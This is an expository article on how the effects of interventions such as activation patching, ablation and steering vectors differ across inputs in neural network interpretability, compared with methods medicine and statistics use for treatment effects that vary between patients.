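# Heterogeneous effects of causal interventions in neural network interpretability

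## How researchers intervene on a network, and what counts as partial success

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants are learned from data rather than set by a programmer, so researchers can't learn its method by reading the code. Instead, they run the network on an input, record the intermediate numbers (its activations), change some of them and see how this affects the output. Each deliberate change is called an intervention. If changing one part of the network changes the output, that part plays some causal role in producing it.

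The same intervention often has different effects on different inputs. It may change the output as expected on most of them, have no effect on some and change the output in the opposite direction on the rest. Researchers call real differences of this kind heterogeneity, and they disagree about what it implies for a claim about how a network works. Most of the evidence comes from language models built on one design, the transformer.

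### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Each input token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues explain in *PatchLens* (2026), their account of a teaching tool for non-experts. The vector at each position, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron processes the information at each position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the stream into the scores, called logits, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities.

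GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It is tiny by present standards, but interpretability researchers know it well, largely because of one task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences, such as one that begins with Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to", where the sensible next word is "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the network by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 prompts, the mean difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

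Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit difference to probability as a measure of an intervention's effect. A logit difference of 3.5 means the right name is about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that predicts that some name comes next, cancels out in the subtraction. Components' effects on logits are also roughly additive, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A study that measured probabilities could therefore find that an intervention's effect differs greatly between inputs solely because of the scale.

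### Ablation and patching

The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see how the network's behavior changes. The simplest method is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and switched to mean ablation, replacing a component's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. This removes information that varies across those sentences, such as which name is present, and keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that a name belongs there. A researcher can also take the replacement value from a single other input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this resample ablation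 and treat it as the same as activation patching.

Activation patching, still the field's standard method for assigning causal responsibility, compares a clean prompt that produces the behaviour of interest with a corrupted prompt that does not. The choice of corruption determines what the experiment can detect. Changing "John" to "Mary" in one place shows how the network handles the identity of the repeated name, but it cannot detect processing that both prompts share, such as recognising that a word is a name. Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends swapping words instead, because noise may put the network into states that ordinary text never produces.

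Patching can be done in two directions. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the clean activation it replaced was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. Suppose component C gives the right answer only when A and B both send it the right signal. Restoring A alone then doesn't restore the right answer, because B is still corrupted, while corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If either signal is enough for C, restoring A alone restores the right answer, and corrupting A alone doesn't change the answer because B still sends the right signal.

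GPT-2 small has something like the either-is-enough arrangement. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. So a small effect under ablation is weak evidence that the network doesn't use a component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that noising and denoising measure different quantities, and that the difference between them is an interaction effect, the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network.

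### One prompt through a patch

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the interpretability library TransformerLens, prints GPT-2 small's logit difference for each of eight IOI prompts. A denoising patch on one of these prompts works as follows.

1. In the clean run, the network reads "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the researcher saves its activations. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.337.
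2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary". The right answer is now "John", but the researcher keeps the subtraction the same way round, Mary minus John, and gets −3.202.
3. In the patched run, the network reads the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, the researcher overwrites its output with the one saved from the clean run, and the network computes everything downstream from the substitute. Say the component is head 6 of layer 8, which helps to pass on the information about which name occurs twice, and say the logit difference comes out at −1.24. That last number is illustrative.

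The raw change is 1.96 logits. To judge its size, researchers divide by the whole distance between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (−1.24 + 3.202) / (3.337 + 3.202) = 0.30

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Negative values mean the patch pushed the output further from the clean result, and values above 1 mean it overshot. Here the patch closes 30% of the gap, but the network still answers "John".

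The eight prompts differ even before any patch, with clean logit differences ranging from 1.72 to 5.77 around a mean of 3.55. The gap that a patch has to close is 6.54 logits for the John and Mary pair and 8.37 for a pair about Martin and Amy, so a patch that added 2 logits to both would score 0.31 on the first and 0.24 on the second. The notebook averages the logit differences over all eight prompts before normalising, which gives one figure per component and doesn't show the spread across prompts.

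Some of the spread has little to do with the mechanism under study. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and that a fixed term near the end of the network favours "John" by about 1 logit, a third of the typical logit difference. Running each pair in both directions and averaging the results cancels that bias. Using many more prompts averages out other incidental effects of wording.

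### Steering vectors

Steering adds a vector to a network's activations, whereas ablation and patching replace activations. In a common method, the researcher collects questions with two possible answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not, and records the activations at a chosen layer for each answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations. Multiplying it by a chosen strength and adding it to the residual stream on a new input should push the output towards the behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input and found that it varied widely. On some inputs, called anti-steerable, the vector pushed the output away from the behaviour.

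### Circuits, faithfulness and swaps

Researchers usually intervene on single components to support a larger claim about a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they propose carries out a task. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 heads, which together find the names in a sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others carry that information to the end of the sentence and steer the name-copying heads away from that name. The circuit also includes heads that make the right answer less likely, and the team could only guess why.

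To test such a proposal, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. For the IOI circuit the mean logit difference moved by 0.46 from the full network's 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of full performance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a ratio with the same shape as the recovery formula:

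faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full network − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the network with every component ablated. Mueller and colleagues also note that researchers have used the word for two goals: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding every part that affects it, including parts that hurt performance.

Wang and colleagues' score compares averages, which can hide errors on individual prompts. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 3 and 5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 5 and 3. Both means are 4, but the circuit is off by 2 logits on each prompt.

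An interchange intervention is an activation patch used to test a prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the formal theory, which treats both the network and a simpler high-level model as systems of causes. For IOI, the high-level model could be the three-step procedure above, and the researcher might claim that an internal state of the network stores the repeated name. To test this, the researcher runs the network on a base input in which "John" occurs twice and a source input in which "Mary" does, then copies that state from the source run into the base run. Given the same swap, the high-level model discards "Mary" and outputs "John". If the network also outputs "John", the swap counts as a match.

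Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes it as a graded measure of how well the high-level model fits. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses IIA as its measure of faithfulness, so that term can refer to either kind of test. Each swap scores one or zero, so an IIA of 0.80 means that a fifth of the swaps failed, but it doesn't show whether those failures have anything in common.

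### The effect on one input

Behind most of these scores lies one simple quantity. Write Y₀(x) for the output measure on input x without the intervention and Y₁(x) for the same measure with it. The per-input effect is

τ(x) = Y₁(x) − Y₀(x)

The notation comes from the potential-outcomes framework, which statisticians use to study the effects of treatments on people. In the patch above, Y₀ is −3.202, Y₁ is −1.24 and τ is 1.96. The average effect is the mean of τ(x) over a stated set of inputs. The set is part of the claim because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a patching result applies only to the prompts used to obtain it.

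Here are five invented prompts, with a denoising patch on the same component in each.

| Prompt | Y₀: corrupted run | Y₁: patched run | τ: per-input effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.2 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| B | −2.7 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| C | −3.8 | −2.5 | +1.3 |
| D | −1.7 | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| E | −5.0 | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Mean | −3.28 | −2.38 | +0.90 |

Patching this component moves the network towards the clean answer on prompts A, B and C, has no effect on D, and moves the network away from the clean answer on E. The average effect is positive, so a report that gave only the bottom row would hide these differences. Counting right answers would hide them too. Every patched value is still below zero, which means the wrong name stays ahead on all five prompts, and a researcher using that measure would record no effect on any of them.

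The same average of 0.90 could come from any of three patterns, which can all pass for partial success but call for different next steps. The patch might add 0.9 on each of the five prompts, as one would expect if many components contribute to the behavior. The claim that the component contributes then holds on every prompt, but the rest of the explanation is missing. Or the patch might add 4.5 on one prompt and nothing on the other four. The claim then holds only for that prompt, and researchers have to find out how it differs from the others. Or the patch might add 3.0 on three prompts and subtract 2.25 on two. Anyone who applied the patch because of its average effect would then make the result worse on two of the five prompts. With different numbers, the gains and losses would cancel to zero even though the component matters on every input.

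Researchers tend to interpret intervention effects that vary across inputs in four ways, and one paper may support several of them. The first is to report the average effect with its uncertainty and treat the spread as variation around it. The second is to look for different mechanisms on different inputs. The third is stricter and counts failures against the claim. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a single mismatched swap is a counterexample to the claim that a high-level model describes the network exactly. The fourth is to question the intervention itself, since the same procedure may disturb the network in different ways on different inputs.

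## How statistics and medicine study effects that differ between people

A drug's effect, like a patch's, can vary. It may help some patients, do nothing for others and harm the rest. Statisticians have worked out how much a trial can reveal about this variation, starting from the same pair of quantities, Y₀ and Y₁. Here they are a patient's potential outcomes without and with treatment, and the difference Y₁ − Y₀ is the treatment's effect on that patient. Jerzy Neyman used such pairs to analyse farm experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin brought them into medical and social research in 1974.

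A drug's effect on a patient is the difference between the patient's outcome with the drug and without it, but researchers can observe only one of these outcomes. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Randomised trials get round it by estimating the average effect instead of each patient's effect. If chance decides who gets the drug, the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect.

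### What recovery rates leave open

That average can result from very different effects on individuals. In *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, Senn (2018) imagined an antidepressant trial in which 30% of patients did well on a placebo and 50% did well on the drug. The average effect is 20 percentage points. The drug could have helped 20% of patients and made no difference to the other 80%, but other combinations of individual effects would give the same average.

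The trial doesn't support that conclusion. *Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) divides patients with a yes/no outcome into four types: those who recover either way, those who never recover, those whom the drug helps and those whom it hurts. Let *a* be the share who recover either way. Everyone who recovers on the placebo is either in that group or would have been hurt by the drug, so the share hurt is 30% − *a*. By the same reasoning, the share helped is 50% − *a*, and the share who never recover is 20% + *a*. No share can be negative, so *a* can be anything from 0 to 30%.

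| Recover either way | Helped | Hurt | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 15% | 35% | 15% | 35% |
| 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Every row gives the same trial result, so the drug may have harmed nobody, or it may have harmed 30% of the patients while helping half of them. In general, if r₀ is the recovery rate without treatment and r₁ the rate with it, the share of patients harmed is at least max(0, r₀ − r₁) and at most min(r₀, 1 − r₁) (Kallus, 2022, *What's the Harm?*). The recovery rates alone can't narrow this range.

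A bigger trial measures the 30% and the 50% more precisely but doesn't narrow the range of values *a* can take. Zhang and Richardson put this in terms of prediction. A patient's effect is −1 if the drug hurts, 0 if it changes nothing and +1 if it helps. Whenever both recovery rates lie between 5% and 95%, the only interval guaranteed to cover 95% of patients' effects runs from −1 to +1, which includes every possible effect.

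Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range of how many the drug might hurt. Suppose half of them have a mild form of the illness, and 50% of these recover on the placebo and 90% on the drug. The other half have a severe form, and 10% recover on either. The overall recovery rates are still 30% on the placebo and 50% on the drug. But the drug can hurt at most 10% of the mild cases, since only 10% of them fail to recover on it, and at most 10% of the severe cases, since only 10% would have recovered without it. So the drug hurts between 0% and 10% of all patients, whereas the overall rates alone allowed up to 30%.

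Statisticians have not settled how useful such limits are. Zhang and Richardson point to a debate between Mueller and Pearl (2022) and Dawid and Senn (2023) over using individual effects, or bounds on them, to choose a patient's treatment. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) is part of work that uses the random assignment itself to put confidence limits on the distribution of individual effects, including the share of people who benefited.

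### Many patterns behind one average

The same problem arises with outcomes on a continuous scale. Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, drew eight graphs of individual effects that all average 0.1. Four of them show no rule for who gets a larger effect. The effect is either 0.1 for everybody, spread between 0 and 0.2, spread so widely that most people benefit and some are harmed, or zero for nearly everyone and large for a few. In the other four, the effect depends on something researchers could measure beforehand, such as a student's test score. As that measure increases, the effect rises in a straight line, starts only above a threshold, rises from a threshold to a plateau, or peaks in the middle. A medical treatment's effect could peak in the middle if the healthiest patients don't need the treatment and the sickest get it too late.

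The second set of graphs also shows how the choice of subjects can mislead researchers. If a study recruited only people from the upper half of the range, all four patterns would look close to a straight line, and a researcher who extended that line to everyone else would draw wrong conclusions about them.

These plots are hypothetical. No trial of patients could produce them directly, because each point is the difference between two possible outcomes for one patient, and researchers see only one of them. Gelman and colleagues think that this is why people so easily assume a constant effect. They also defend reporting averages, because a randomised trial can estimate an average effect without further assumptions, while differences between groups require much larger samples. Under the reasonable assumptions that the groups are equal in size and the interaction is half as large as the main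 effect, it takes 16 times as many people to estimate the interaction as to estimate the main effect. Comparing two half-samples doubles the standard error, so the interaction is four times smaller relative to its standard error than the main effect is. Making up that factor of four takes 16 times the sample, because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size.

A follow-up paper, *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026), recommends that researchers planning a study first consider how the effect might vary between people, then work out the average from that distribution. For example, if a tutoring scheme would raise scores by 0.5 points for the 20% of students who attend and have no effect on the rest, the expected average effect is 0.1 points.

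### Effects within groups

Medical researchers can't measure individual effects, so they estimate conditional average effects, which are the average effects among people who share some recorded traits. Some papers call these "individualized" effects, a term easily confused with "individual" effects. Even within a group that shares traits, such as 60-year-old women with high blood pressure, people may still differ from one another in any of the ways above.

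To find out whether an effect differs between two groups, researchers test for an interaction. They subtract one group's effect from the other's and compare the result with its own standard error. Suppose a drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points in women and by 4 in men, with a standard error of 4 in each group. The effect in women is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is conventionally significant, and the effect in men is 1 standard error from zero, which is not. The difference between the groups is 6 points, with a standard error of 5.7 (the square root of 4² + 4²). Chance could easily have produced a difference of that size, so these results are not good evidence that the drug works only in women.

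An interaction is quantitative if the effect differs between groups in size but not in direction. It is qualitative if the direction differs, so that the treatment helps one group and harms another. Only a qualitative interaction changes which treatment is better for a group, leaving aside cost and side effects. Gail and Simon published a test for qualitative interactions in 1985. It adds up the squared standardised effects separately for the groups that appear to benefit and the groups that appear to be harmed. The test is positive only if both sums are large, so one small negative estimate among many positive ones isn't enough.

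In trials, high-dose heparin, a blood thinner, may have affected some patients hospitalised with Covid-19 differently from others. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a reanalysis that found no overall benefit, a clear benefit in the 60% of patients at lower risk, and apparent harm in those who already needed intensive care. Reporting only the average would have suggested that heparin made no difference.

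Even a genuine interaction doesn't identify its cause. A trial randomizes the drug but not the patients' age or blood pressure, so a recorded trait may stand in for others correlated with it. *The PATH Statement Explanation and Elaboration Document* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats most interactions as descriptive. If a drug works less well in older patients, for example, the reason may be their kidney function rather than age itself. This doesn't stop a doctor from using the interaction to predict who will benefit, but it is a serious obstacle for a researcher who wants to know why the effects differ.

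### How a causal forest finds groups

Testing one trait at a time is slow, and a search through many traits turns up false subgroups. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed a method that searches automatically and still gives valid confidence intervals in large samples, given some technical conditions. It is called a causal forest, and in its main version it works like this:

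1. Draw a random subsample of the patients and divide it into two halves.
2. Use the first half to grow a tree. The algorithm splits the patients on some trait, say at age 60, and then splits the resulting groups again. It picks the splits that make the estimated effects differ most between groups.
3. Drop the second half of the patients into the finished tree. In each final group, called a leaf, subtract the mean outcome of the untreated patients from the mean outcome of the treated ones.
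4. Repeat with fresh subsamples to grow many trees. To predict the effect for a new patient, find that patient's leaf in every tree and average the estimates.

Wager and Athey call a tree honest if it never uses the same patient's outcome both to choose the splits and to estimate the effects. Otherwise, the algorithm could pick a group because its results looked good by chance, then use those same results to produce an overly favorable estimate. This separation wastes little information, because a patient whose outcome is used to choose splits in one tree can be used to estimate effects in another.

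Wager and Athey rely on mathematical guarantees about their model's errors because the fundamental problem rules out an ordinary test set. A researcher who builds a model to predict house prices can check it against the prices of houses the model has never seen. A model that predicts treatment effects can't be checked this way, because no patient's true effect is on record.

### Baseline risk and direct models of the effect

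*The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) presents guidance for medical trials from a panel of 16 experts. It distinguishes two ways to predict who benefits.

In risk modelling, researchers first predict each patient's risk of the bad outcome from traits recorded before the trial, ignoring treatment. They then sort the patients by predicted risk, for example into four equal groups, and compare treated with untreated patients within each group. One reason for doing this is that the same relative effect gives a larger absolute benefit to patients at higher risk. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks whatever the patient's risk, it lowers a 40% risk to 30%, a gain of 10 percentage points, but a 4% risk to 3%, a gain of only one. Side effects may be worth accepting for the larger gain but not for the smaller one.

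Effect modelling estimates the variation directly. In its simplest form the model is

predicted outcome = a + b × trait + c × treatment + d × (trait × treatment)

where treatment is 1 or 0 and d is the interaction, the amount by which the effect changes with each unit of the trait. Causal forests are a more flexible version of the same approach. They can detect patterns that have nothing to do with baseline risk, but they also have many more chances to fit noise. The PATH panel preferred risk modelling when a trial has shown an overall benefit, and recommended effect models only when researchers already have good reason to believe in a particular interaction.

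Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports, covering 162 trials, that cited this guidance. Researchers reported variation in 23 of 31 analyses that used risk models, and the reviewers judged 20 of those 23 claims credible (87%). Researchers also reported it in 31 of 41 analyses that used effect models, but only 10 of those claims were credible (32%). The comparison slightly favors risk models because the reviewers' criteria reward a small number of comparisons and prior evidence, which risk models have almost by design. Trials whose analysts cite the PATH guidance also do not represent trials in general. Still, these limitations do not easily explain the instability of the effect models. Two teams ran causal forests on the same pair of blood-pressure trials, and only one found variation. In another report, the evidence changed with the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the algorithm.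 Nine of the 10 credible effect models had passed a test on a separate set of patients.

Of the 65 reports, 24 found credible variation large enough to change treatment decisions for some patients. In one trial, the drug apixaban roughly halved the rate of blood clots in cancer patients overall, but the two thirds of participants at lowest risk got no benefit and bled more.

### Variation in response and variation in effect

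A patient who improves on a drug might have improved without it, and might not improve the next time they take it. Senn, a statistician who spent years on drug trials, thinks doctors mistakenly ignore this in much of their search for special subgroups. They label patients "responders" if they improve and "non-responders" if they don't, and then look for a gene that separates the two groups.

He describes a trial that gave 71 patients two doses of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, and 14 only to the higher dose, all of which makes sense. The other eight responded only to the lower dose. Drugs don't usually work like that, so the most likely explanation is that the patients' condition varied from one occasion to the next. If the trial had compared two different drugs, researchers might well have concluded that those eight patients were biologically suited to one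 of them.

Classifying patients as responders by a cut-off makes it even harder to tell whether a drug's effect differs between people. *Responder despondency* (Senn, 2014) gives the example of asthma trials that count a 15% improvement in lung function as a response. A patient who scores 14% and another who scores 16% fall into different categories, but they could easily switch categories if measured on another day. In a thought experiment from the same article, a graph shows every patient's outcome on both the drug and the placebo, with the same gap between the two points for everyone. A trial in effect erases one point per patient at random. The remaining points are scattered, with some treated patients doing badly and some untreated ones doing well, and nobody can tell from them that the effect was constant.

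He recommends giving the same patient the drug and the placebo several times each, in random order, to see whether the difference between their effects is stable. This only works for chronic or recurring conditions, and even then an earlier treatment may affect the response to a later one.

There is also an indirect check. If a treatment's effects vary, they usually change the spread of the outcomes as well as the mean:

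variance of Y₁ = variance of Y₀ + variance of the effect + 2 × covariance of Y₀ and the effect

*Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of published trials, found that in most of them treatment barely changed the variability of outcomes or reduced it. This is consistent with a roughly constant effect but doesn't prove one. If a drug benefits patients most when they would otherwise have done worst, it brings outcomes closer together, which can cancel the extra spread caused by its effect varying between patients.

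Other researchers start from the opposite assumption. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, an article on intensive-care research, attributes decades of negative trials in that field to patients who share a diagnosis but respond differently. It points to breast cancer, where the drug trastuzumab works for tumours that carry the HER2 marker. Senn does not object to the HER2 example, because such trials define the subgroup in advance and test it. A negative average is weaker evidence that patients respond differently, because it could result either from benefits and harms that cancel out or from a treatment that does nothing for anybody.

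### A network shows both outcomes

Most of these difficulties come from the missing outcome. In a neural network, a researcher can observe both potential outcomes for the same input, because the weights stay fixed after training and one run doesn't affect the next. The invented table of five prompts in the previous section has columns for both Y₀ and Y₁, and no clinical trial could fill in both for the same patient.

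Researchers can count the share of prompts that an intervention harms, whereas Kallus could only put bounds on the share of patients harmed. They can plot the real effect on each input in the style of the causal quartets. They can also fit an ordinary regression to the effects on some prompts and check its predictions against the measured effects on others, which Wager and Athey rule out for patients. Finally, researchers can change some traits of a prompt, such as its length or a name in it, while keeping most of the rest fixed. This makes it easier to find out whether a trait causes the difference in effects or is only correlated with it.

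Researchers who use methods from medicine to study neural networks sometimes assume that they also face medicine's problem of missing outcomes. *A03 — Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE*, a page in an online framework for checking claims about circuits, proposes measuring conditional average effects for each component. This is a good idea, because a head with an average effect of 0.3 might, in the page's example, have an effect of 0.9 on complex sentences and none on simple ones. But the page also repeats the standard statement that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit. Its own formula contradicts this, since it takes the logit difference with the component active, subtracts the logit difference with the component ablated on the same prompt, and averages the results. The page also recommends a causal forest, a method usually used to make up for the missing outcome. No outcome is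 missing here, though a forest may still be a convenient way to search for groups.

### Where uncertainty comes back

The effects are exact only for the prompts the researcher ran. Most claims are about a wider set, such as all sentences of a certain kind, so they are subject to ordinary sampling error. If an ablation harms 8 of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the share in the wider set is probably between 4% and 15%. Running more prompts can narrow this interval as far as the researcher likes, unlike the 0–30% interval in the drug example. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that interpretability papers usually summarise such experiments with a single estimate, which makes it hard to tell a stable causal claim from an accident of sampling or of how the researchers ran the evaluation. Dividing the prompts into groups makes each sample smaller. For example, splitting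 40 prompts evenly into four groups leaves ten in each.

Chance also affects the outcome when it is generated text. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose a model refuses each prompt in a set half the time, and a steering vector doesn't change this. A researcher who generates one answer per prompt with the vector and one without will find that the vector seems to cause a refusal on about a quarter of the prompts and prevent one on another quarter. Senn's asthma example has the same problem and the same remedy, but the remedy is much easier to apply here. The researcher can generate many answers per prompt under each condition and compare the refusal rates, or compare the model's probabilities directly without sampling.

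A third difficulty is that potential outcomes make sense only if "with the treatment" means something definite. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this point to interpretability and credits it to the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán. The instruction "ablate this head" is indefinite because it doesn't specify the replacement value. According to *Case Studies*, another page in the same online framework, the IOI circuit's faithfulness is 87% under mean ablation but below 50% under other methods.

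If the replacement activation comes from another input, the donor, then the per-input effect depends on both the prompt and the donor. Two prompts may then show different effects only because they had different donors. Gelman and colleagues make the same distinction for people, between variation in the effect of one treatment and variation in the treatment itself. In a network the two are easy to separate, at least in principle. With 100 prompts and 50 donors, 5,000 patched runs cover every combination and show how much of the variation in effects comes from the prompts and how much from the donors.

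### The choice of scale

Even exact effects can appear to vary because of how a researcher measures them. Kent and colleagues call variation in treatment effects "a scale dependent concept". In the heart-attack example, the relative effect is constant but the absolute effects are very unequal. In neural networks, this problem is worst when the measure is a count of right answers.

Suppose an intervention adds exactly 1 to the logit difference between two answers on every input. The table below lists this difference as the margin for five invented inputs. The probability column assumes that these two answers are the only possible ones.

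| Margin before | Margin after | Change in margin | Change in probability of the right answer | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −1.5 | +1 | +11 points | none (still wrong) |
| −0.6 | +0.4 | +1 | +24 points | wrong to right |
| −0.2 | +0.8 | +1 | +24 points | wrong to right |
| +0.4 | +1.4 | +1 | +20 points | none (already right) |
| +3.0 | +4.0 | +1 | +3 points | none (already right) |

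On the logit scale, the intervention has the same effect on every input, but on the yes/no scale it works on two inputs and fails on three. Only the inputs whose margin started between −1 and 0 flip. A researcher who looked only at the last column might search for a second mechanism to explain the three failures. They might even find a property that separates the groups, such as sentence length, if longer sentences tend to have margins just below zero. That property would predict success well because it is a proxy for the starting margin, but it would not explain how the component works. The starting margin plays the same role here as baseline risk does in the PATH guidance.

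The roughly additive logit scale is better for studying mechanisms. But someone who wants to know whether a steering vector will stop a model from giving a harmful answer cares about how often it flips the answer, much as a patient cares about absolute risk.

Differences in the direction of an effect are more robust to the choice of scale. If an intervention raises the margin on one input and lowers it on another, the effects will also have opposite signs in probabilities. A yes/no measure may record no change, but it can't reverse either effect. Anti-steerable inputs differ from other inputs in this way, so the choice between logits and probabilities can't account for them. The direction of an average effect can still depend on the scale. Suppose an intervention moves the margin from 3 to 5 on one input and from 0.5 to −0.5 on another. The average margin rises by half a logit, but the probability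 rises by 4 percentage points on the first input and falls by 24 on the second, an average loss of 10.

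## First view: report the average effect, with its uncertainty

Researchers usually want to explain how a network does a task, not how it completes one sentence. To propose a circuit for indirect object identification is therefore to make a claim about a population of sentences, and the circuit's faithfulness score is an average over that population. On this view, one prompt on which the circuit does badly doesn't refute the claim, just as one patient who fails to improve doesn't refute the average result of a drug trial.

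The best argument for this view is that much of the scatter in published results comes from finite samples. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured this scatter by resampling a circuit's 200 test prompts at random twice, comparing the two faithfulness scores, and repeating this 2,000 times. The scores differed by more than 5.6 percentage points in 5% of the pairs for the median test set, and by more than 21.9 points in 5% of the pairs for the least stable set they kept. A researcher who finds a 5-point gap between two kinds of prompt therefore has little reason yet to look for a second mechanism.

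### Circuit discovery as estimation

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the search for a circuit as an estimation problem with three steps.

1. For each input and each connection between components (an edge), patch the edge and record how much the output changes.
2. Average each edge's scores over the dataset, to estimate its mean over all the inputs and corruptions that the claim covers.
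3. Apply a selection rule, such as keeping the edges with the largest averages. The edges that remain are the circuit.

They computed exact scores for GPT-2 small on IOI and on Greater-Than, a task in which the network has to complete a date with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was typically about half its mean. The average can still be estimated precisely, since 100 inputs reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean. But exact scores take a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and each takes two runs per input, so 1,000 inputs need about 65 million runs. Most researchers instead use edge attribution patching, which estimates every patch's effect from the output's sensitivity to tiny changes. With these estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

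Small errors in the averages can then change which edges the selection rule keeps. Suppose it keeps 200 edges, and the edges ranked 200th and 201st have true averages of 0.50 and 0.48. If each edge's effect has a standard deviation of half its mean, and the errors in the two averages are independent, a sample of 100 inputs will put these two edges in the wrong order about 28% of the time. If many edges lie near the cut-off, the circuit can change a lot even when every average barely changes.

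Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change by rerunning the whole search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by drawing inputs from the original dataset with replacement. In other tests, they used newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits, where overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

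| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
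| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a bootstrap overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight rows reaches it. The gap between the first two columns is odd, because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a fresh dataset. Some of the gap may come from how Méloux and colleagues built the datasets. Overlap also counts every edge equally, so it can be low even if the most important edges never change. Rai and colleagues got an overlap of only 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same dataset, though random sets of edges of the same size as those circuits would overlap by 0.026.

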